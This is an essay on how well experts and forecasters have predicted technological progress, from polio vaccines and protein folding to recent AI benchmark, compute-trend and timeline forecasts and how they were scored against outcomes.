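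It is harder to say whether Burnet was wrong about which kind of research would help more. Observational studies showed that smoking causes lung cancer, and that finding has probably saved more lives than any gene-based drug.

Burnet is a better example than Rutherford of a failure of imagination. In 1971 nobody could join DNA from different organisms and get it to work in a living cell. Biochemists learned to do this within about two years, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria. In *What Viruses Might Do for a Living*, the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas thought a committee of the brightest biochemists of the late 1960s would have been highly unlikely to guess that this technique would come next.

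Burnet had made a similar forecast in 1949, when he wrote that no means of controlling polio was "at present visible" and added that he hoped to be proved wrong. That year American researchers reported growing the virus in cultures of ordinary human tissue, which made a vaccine practical. Jonas Salk's vaccine won approval in 1955.

### Protein structure before and after 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. By the early 1970s biochemists had good evidence that the order of the amino acids fixes the shape, but they could not calculate the shape from the order. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions, the chain has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to try one by one. Yet proteins fold quickly, so there had to be some shortcut.

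Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested methods of predicting protein shapes every two years. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. They score predictions from 0 to 100 and treat about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. In the decade to 2016, the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 or below. In 2018 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, reached nearly 60. A redesigned version scored 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020, and its median score across all the proteins was 92. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said he had wondered whether researchers would ever solve the problem.

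Few experts had called accurate prediction impossible. Many thought it was far off, but the evidence for this comes mostly from what they said afterwards, since nobody seems to have collected dated forecasts from the field. Their caution was reasonable in 2016, after ten years of little progress, but less so after the jump in 2018.

Clarke's scheme does not fit this case well. The ingredients were public. Laboratories had deposited some 170,000 known structures in a shared database, and biologists knew that parts of a protein that touch each other tend to mutate together over the course of evolution. So it might look like a failure of nerve. But nobody could know that these ingredients were enough until someone had built and tested the system. (AlphaFold predicts the final shape and does not explain how the chain gets there, so part of the old problem remains open.)

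### The vaccine that came early

For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) asked 28 vaccine specialists in June and July 2020 when three milestones would be reached. The specialists, mostly in Canada, had worked on vaccines for a median of 25 years. Each gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date. Kish (2020) reports their typical answers in *McGill-CMU Study*, and the last column shows what happened.

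| Milestone in the US or Canada | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of at least 5,000 people reports results | Dec 2020 | Mar 2021 | Jul 2021 | Nov 2020 |
| A vaccine is available to those at highest risk | Feb 2021 | Mar–Apr 2021 | Dec 2021 | Dec 2020 |
| A vaccine is available to the general public | Jun 2021 | Sep–Oct 2021 | Jul 2022 | Apr–May 2021 |

All three milestones arrived before the typical "soonest" date. The specialists also gave the first large trial a 40% chance of failing to show a benefit, but it found the vaccine about 95% effective. A follow-up, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022), found that the public had been about as pessimistic as the experts. US officials, who had spoken of early 2021, came closer, but they also had political incentives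 to sound hopeful, so people had reason to discount what they said.

The experts had not dismissed the vaccine altogether. *Development and implementation of a potential coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) vaccine*, a review of vaccine trials, gives 5 to 10 years as the normal time to bring a vaccine to market, and even the hurried Ebola vaccine took five. In the survey *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23% of respondents thought there would never be a useful vaccine. But even a hospital manager who relied on the experts' less pessimistic range would have ruled out vaccinating staff in December 2020, when vaccination began.

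Anyone who judged by past vaccines would have missed four things that sped up the work:

- **Earlier research.** Besides their long work on messenger RNA, scientists had studied MERS, a related coronavirus, and knew which viral protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna and US government scientists settled on a design within days of seeing the new virus's genome.
- **Overlapping trials.** Companies normally finish one phase and study the results before they pay for the next. In 2020 they overlapped the phases and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked.
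- **Public money.** Overlapping saves time but wastes a great deal of money if a vaccine fails, so governments carried much of the risk. In July the US government gave Moderna another $472 million as its final trial began. Pfizer took no US development money but had a large advance order.
- **High infection rates.** A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill, not on a set date. Suppose 20,000 people receive a placebo and the trial needs 160 cases. If one person in a thousand falls ill each month, this takes eight months, but at four in a thousand it takes two.

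Kane and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so nobody can say which of these factors the specialists underrated. The specialists must have known about the earlier research, and by June the overlapping trials and public funding were in the news. The autumn surge in infections and the vaccine's high efficacy were harder to foresee. The specialists knew that a fast vaccine was possible but gave ranges that were too narrow, an error that fits neither of Clarke's categories.

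### "No one can say how it would be done"

People often put a technology in the distant future because nobody knows how to build it. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, discussed rockets that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city. He told senators he didn't think "anyone in the world knows how to do such a thing", and was confident that nobody would for a very long time. Soviet engineers flew a rocket with more than that range in 1957. The argument runs:

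1. Nobody can now say how to do it.
2. Therefore it requires at least one discovery that nobody has made.
3. Such discoveries take a long time.
4. Therefore it is far off.

Someone who says there is no known way to build a technology may be wrong. By Clarke's account, the British government's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell had already worked out that a long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel. To carry a five-ton bomb, it would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 tons for the German V-2. The Americans put long-range rockets aside for years, while the Soviet Union built one of roughly the necessary size. Building it took a great deal of engineering, but the basic principles were already known.

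A forecast based on the difficulty of known methods can fail when someone invents a new one. In 2002 Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, reviewed two books about redesigning human beings. He listed the steps needed to produce a genetically engineered baby, from altering embryonic cells to cloning from them, and judged the technology several decades away at best. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited directly with CRISPR, a tool that did not exist in 2002. The obstacles Wilmut listed had not stopped He Jiankui. But the edits were crude and a Chinese court jailed him, so Wilmut was still right to doubt the designer babies in the books.

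The claim that discoveries take a long time is the weakest step, because waiting times vary so much. Mathematicians waited 167 years for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he had found one with Claude. In 1936 the physicist Niels Bohr said that useful atomic energy seemed more remote the more his field learned about nuclear reactions, but chemists had split uranium less than three years later. If discoveries of some kind arrive at random, after 30 years on average, the chance of one within the next ten years is still about 28%. A long average wait is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of an early discovery, and Popper's argument that nobody can foresee a discovery counts against confident distant dates as well as near ones.

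The argument is stronger when years of development must follow a discovery. Eleven years passed between the first demonstration of CRISPR as an editing tool and the approval of a treatment based on it. If a therapy needs an unknown biological mechanism and then a decade of trials, a forecaster can safely say that it will not arrive within five years. Software has no such delay. DeepMind greatly improved on its first AlphaFold result in two years, and forecasters have recently also expected too long a wait for AI's progress in mathematics.

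### The dismissals nobody remembers

According to Clarke, a distinguished but elderly scientist who declares something impossible is "very probably wrong". His evidence was a collection of famous mistakes. People rarely collect the cases in which a sceptic correctly said that something would not work, because there is usually no invention to remember them by.

In 1903 newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium held enough energy to drive a 50-horsepower car around the world. The figure was not absurd, but radium releases its energy over thousands of years, and nobody knew how to speed up the release. The chemist William Ramsay warned in 1911 that the supply of radium was in any case too small to justify high hopes.

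Another concerns ageing. One of the books that Fitzpatrick reviewed in 2002 called the prospects for slowing or reversing key aspects of human ageing "reasonably good" and discussed the consequences of doubling life expectancy. Fitzpatrick replied that treatments to delay ageing remained a distant prospect. Almost 25 years later, regulators have still not approved any drug for slowing human ageing. His view has held so far, though he could yet be proved wrong in the longer run.

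Nobody seems to have measured whether dismissers or enthusiasts are wrong more often. That would require a complete set of claims from both sides, collected before anyone knew the outcomes, with probabilities for the same events by the same dates. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list records what two enthusiasts expected, but not what their contemporaries ruled out. Researchers should also compare claims rather than types of people, because someone can be enthusiastic about one technology and dismissive of another. Clarke, a lifelong enthusiast for space travel, wrote that the story of the railways was "entering its final chapter". Japan opened its first high-speed line two years after his book came out, and China has since built more than 40,000 kilometres of high-speed line.

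Simply counting errors would also favour forecasters who predict the usual outcome. Of the 101 promising medical findings from 1979 to 1983 that researchers later followed up, five led to a licensed treatment within about twenty years. An adviser who dismissed all 101 would have been wrong five times, while one who backed 20, including four of the five successes, would have been wrong 17 times. A research funder should still prefer the second adviser if four new treatments are worth more than the cost of 16 failures.

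Dates also matter for a fair comparison. When a technology arrives, it proves "some day" right and "never" wrong. Until then, neither forecast is settled, because the technology could still arrive. If neither side gives a date, researchers who wait long enough will therefore find mistakes only among those who said "never".

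## Extending a trend into the future

People who distrust both bold promises and flat dismissals often turn to trend extrapolation. They measure how fast something has been changing and assume it will keep changing in the same way. They don't need to know how engineers will solve the remaining problems, but they have to make several choices, and different choices can lead to very different forecasts from the same data.

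The AI evaluation group METR, for example, records how long skilled people take to finish a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task that the system completes half the time. Turning time horizons into a forecast takes five steps:

1. Choose a measure, here the time horizon of the best system available.
2. Choose the past period from which to calculate the rate of change.
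3. Choose a curve, which means deciding what stays constant. It could be the number of hours added each year, or the time the horizon takes to double.
4. Extend the curve to the date of interest.
5. Say in advance what result would show that the trend has ended.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. In a reply to readers of his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the best time horizon at about six hours, doubling every five months. At that rate, it would double twelve times in five years and reach 6 × 2¹², or about 24,600 hours, roughly twelve years of full-time work. If each doubling took seven months, the horizon would reach about 2,300 hours, little more than one year of full-time work. A forecaster who expects 24 hours after ten months could agree beforehand to count anything below 12 hours as a slowdown.

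A wrong starting level distorts a forecast less than a wrong rate does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At one doubling every five months, that error would shift a forecast date by only about six months. The rate could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

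The newest results are the least certain, because the best systems now complete most of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) warned that its estimates increasingly depended on choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but changed those of earlier systems less.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

A test score cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, about a twentyfold increase. Another twentyfold increase in 2026 would put it above 800%. Adding the same number of percentage points each year instead gives a plausible 79% at the end of 2026 but 118% at the end of 2027.

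Forecasters can avoid this by working with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Odds can grow without limit while the score stays below 100%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so if the odds grow by a constant factor, the log-odds rise in a straight line. The score then follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A test with a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones would produce this shape if the systems taking it improved steadily.

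Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he failed to appreciate this. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as a rise from 10% to 20%, not a rise from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

An S-curve can also level off below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, some forecasters expected scores to climb quickly to about 90% by the end of 2025, because they had reached the steep part of the curve. The best score by then was 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling, since errors probably affect only 5 to 10% of the questions and the systems it tested had together solved 87% of them.

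### A worked example

Before extending the FrontierMath trend, a forecaster should check that the scores are comparable. They are only roughly comparable, partly because the set grew from 180 to 290 problems early in 2025. The score for the end of 2024 also depends on whether OpenAI's o3 model is counted. Most systems had solved no more than 2% of the problems, but Epoch AI gives a score of 24% for o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December. OpenAI ran that test itself, probably with a lot of computing power. When the benchmark's makers tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10%.

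Starting from 2%, the calculation for the end of 2026 runs:

- The log-odds of 2% are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89.
- The log-odds of 40.7% are ln(0.407/0.593) = −0.38, a rise of about 3.5 during 2025.
- The same rise again gives 3.14, which corresponds to a score of 96%.

If the starting score is 24%, the rise during 2025 is only about 0.8, and the forecast for the end of 2026 is 60%. If 10% is the fairer measure of o3, the forecast is 81%. According to Todd, the reported score had reached 94% by September 2026, much higher than he had forecast.

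The most accurate of these forecasts therefore uses the score that was already out of date at the end of 2024. Top scores rise in jumps when companies announce new models, so a period that begins just before a jump gives a much faster rate than one that begins just after it. Fitting a line through many models' scores reduces the problem, but FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3.

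The 2% baseline is easy to pick now that the answer is known. FrontierMath is also a convenient choice, because people remember it for how quickly its scores rose. A fair test of the method would require fixing the rule for choosing a baseline in advance and applying it to every benchmark available at the time, including those on which progress later slowed.

Todd also had to choose which period to extrapolate from. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster rate continued. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For the fourth measure, a single straight line with no change of rate was the best fit. That test allowed only five attempts and no outside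 tools, and companies had not been training their models for those conditions.

### Cheap sequencing and expensive drugs

The cost of DNA sequencing shows the same problem over a longer period. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $7 million in October 2007 and $7,700 in October 2011. A forecaster would have predicted a cost of about $240,000 in October 2015 by extending the 2001–2007 trend, or $8 by extending the 2007–2011 trend. The actual cost was about $1,200.

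Laboratories switched around 2008 to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and sequencing prices fell much more slowly once the switch was complete. Someone in 2011 who started from the latest price and applied the older, slower rate of decline would have predicted $1,400, which was nearly right. For AI after 2024, by contrast, it was better to expect the new rate to last than a return to the old one.

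Even a perfect forecast of sequencing costs would have been a poor guide to the supply of new medicines. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly eighty-fold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. The decline continued while sequencing, computing and the automated testing of molecules all became far cheaper.

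"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" attributes the decline partly to the growing stock of good old drugs, many of them now cheap, that a new drug has to improve on. It also blames stricter regulators, loose spending and too much faith in testing molecules faster. A laboratory that tests a thousand times as many molecules against a protein still has no drug if that protein turns out not to matter in the disease.

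Eroom's law then stopped holding as well. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that the decline had stopped around 2010 and that output per dollar had since risen somewhat. It attributed this partly to better genetic evidence about the causes of disease, so cheap sequencing may have helped after a long delay. Companies had also turned to rarer diseases, and a tally of new drugs counts a treatment for a few hundred people the same as one for millions. The recovery may not have continued, since the US regulator approved about 50 new drugs a year from 2018 to 2024, with no clear upward trend, while research spending grew.

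### How one input spoiled a forecast

Some forecasters combine several trends in one model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used this approach to estimate when AI might transform the world. She first estimated how much computation developers would need to train an AI system capable of this, using comparisons with biology ("biological anchors") such as the computing capacity of a human brain. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow, based on trends in spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of training methods. The forecast date was when the available computation would meet the requirement.

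Cotra's central estimate fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data collected by Epoch AI. She came close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was about 200%. She also left out the growing length of training runs, which was a smaller error in the same direction. Together, these errors led her to project 3.6-fold annual growth in "effective" computation, which counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently developers use it, while the later data put that growth at 10.7-fold.

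A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 2020 effective computation had to grow a trillion-fold, at a constant rate.

| Growth rate used | Growth per year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with only training efficiency corrected | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| The later estimate | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The full model gave later dates than the first row partly because it allowed for slower growth in spending. An updated version of the model gives a date of about 2030 with the later inputs.

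The strange biological comparisons that many critics attacked turned out to matter little, because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out. One comparison used all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Even a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by only about two years at Cotra's growth rate, while an error in the growth rate builds up every year.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on training efficiency than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on the narrow image-recognition test but could not yet practise on transformative AI. Later research suggested that efficiency improves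 faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simple improvements.

The correct figure is still uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved by nearly 90% a year, which is between Cotra's figure and the later one. But the experiment left out the largest models and the companies' secret methods.

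Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as training efficiency. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now expect. Ranges would have made the result vaguer, but also shown which input most needed more research.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, arguing that if she had used a higher figure for efficiency, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study, which left little room to adjust. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision, which moved the date to about 2040, changed several other inputs. Nobody can know what she would have done, but forecasters can reduce such suspicion by publishing their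 inputs before they calculate a date.

Many current forecasts are close to 2030, but no outcome has yet confirmed them, so they do not show that Cotra missed the correct answer. Events so far have tested the model's inputs, but not whether a trillion-fold increase in computation, or any other increase, is enough.

### Did AI progress speed up in 2026?

Cotra later moved to METR, where she worked on a possible break in another trend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the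 right piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, though other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten times. The typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and at a rate of 17% a year after it.

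OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rapid fall should end when the backlog runs out. The writer does not claim to be sure of this, but favors it unless someone offers a better explanation.

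Another LessWrong writer found a similar pattern in Epoch AI's index of general AI ability. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, reports that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but someone watching only the industry's best model could mistake this for two accelerations, the second building on the first.

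*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows Anthropic's loss curve, which also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This is some evidence against a cause peculiar to OpenAI. The two companies tested their models on different texts, so their losses are not directly comparable.

The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which can alter the scores, and that it used little test material. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

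Even if loss really is falling faster, AI systems may not be becoming useful seven times as fast. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, while the finished systems improved enormously. Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In December 2026 METR researchers reported no matching break in two broader indices of ability. A forecaster who extrapolated loss alone would have underestimated progress before 2026 and might overestimate it now. If loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the catch-up explanation will become much harder to defend.

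### How far to trust a trend

A trend reflects the work of thousands of people and many causes that no forecaster could list. Alexander defends extrapolation by pointing to Moore's law, US economic output and the spread of solar panels, all of which followed fairly steady trends for decades. He suggests starting with equal chances that AI progress will be slower than the trend, about on it, or faster. That gives a two-thirds chance that progress will at least keep up, so anyone who is nearly certain of a slowdown needs a specific reason. Todd's experience supports extrapolation, since his forecasts would have been better if he had trusted the recent trend more.

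But Alexander's examples are trends that lasted, and people rarely remember a trend that held for three years and then changed. Equal chances are also harder to justify over long periods. A company that spent $1 billion on training and tripled the amount every year would be spending more than $2 trillion a year after seven years, so growth in spending must eventually slow.

*Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, makes a more general objection. Astronomers can extrapolate the paths of planets because the laws of motion will be the same next century. Technology trends depend partly on people's decisions, which can change overnight, and the trends eventually reach limits. Moore's law, for example, began to break down as transistor parts approached the size of a few atoms. The column concludes that the most useful answer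 to a request for a prediction is often "I don't know".

When a forecast looks only a year or two ahead and companies have already paid for the computers involved, the recent trend is usually a better starting point than a guess about when it will end. For a forecast ten years ahead, the forecaster also needs to identify what could run out first, such as money, electricity or unsolved test questions, and estimate when.

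Forecasters can also repeat the calculation with several reasonable periods and publish all the results. Someone who did this for sequencing in 2011 would have predicted a 2015 cost of between $8 and $1,400 per genome. That range would have looked absurdly wide, but it would have included the actual cost.

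## How recent forecasts of AI progress turned out

Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and later scored them. Their results are better evidence than the old lists of predictions because the organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, though some came close and a few overestimated it.

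In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems. They expected the best score in mid-2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in his next contest again expected too little progress for 2023, and that AI experts expected even less.

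### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that came about:

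| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad result gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. Both scores are very poor, even though the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely.

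Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may reflect knowledge of AI, but a general optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern.

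Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two rules that require no judgement, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both rules. Assuming no change would have forecast AI benchmarks poorly, so its good overall result mostly reflects the mix of questions.

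Combining participants' forecasts helped a good deal, as the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. The median may have slightly outperformed the assumption of no change, but there was no sign that it outperformed trend extrapolation.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers deserved more trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Accuracy varied little among the participants, so the comparison could have missed a modest correlation, but the results give no basis for choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% as estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI.

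More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, it would again count heavily in the experts' favour.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people replied. They were an unusual group. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, mostly of five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

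| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
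| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were accurate, except the one for Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it for fear of alarming regulators and the public. The RE-Bench result is less exact than it looks because the best recorded score covers only five of the seven tasks, and other strong models had not been tested on them.

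The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The respondents were among the most enthusiastic AI forecasters, yet they expected only about half the actual sales. The organisers had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, far below actual revenue.

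Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

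People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Someone who expects human-level AI in several decades may think benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that dispute.

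### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* (2025) described month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note explaining that they considered this the most likely course, but that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought events would probably happen later than in the scenario.

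The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, so that a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

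The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power. The graders had also written the scenario themselves, though they published a spreadsheet that others can check. They reported an error in a graph accompanying the scenario. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks had advanced at 66% of the pace shown by the erroneous line and 104% of the pace shown by a corrected one.

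In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, because they dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the poor one for SWE-bench. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged misses that a percentage does not capture well. In the scenario, China merged its AI projects in mid-2026 and gave them high priority, but there was no sign that this had happened. In one survey, public concern about AI had not risen as predicted either.

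By November the group thought that events were ahead of the scenario in one important respect, how much AI was speeding up its own progress. The evaluators at METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level not reached in the scenario until five months later. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI system in 2027 that would do a leading company's research better than the best human researchers.

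This change of view relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, and at the lower end there would have been much less for the group's models to explain. The forecasters have also changed direction before. Their expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported faster progress in coding than they had expected. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a company or government that planned around any one of these dates would have had to revise its plans within months.

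### The expert panel and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts every month from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies who warn of imminent superintelligence. It also finds that each expert's own uncertainty accounts for about half of the variation in their answers and disagreement between experts for the other half, so a single median doesn't show how widely their opinions range.

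Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared many of its forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table shows some of his results and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
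| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, within weeks of the survey |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

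The new model's programming score of 33% matched the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each one changed the score by almost seven points, and a few more correct answers could easily push it past a forecast. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four best systems had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The new model solved five. Todd gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, so the forecast was probably too low even allowing for the small number of problems.

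Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He says a good rule of thumb would have been that anything a company leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment so far.

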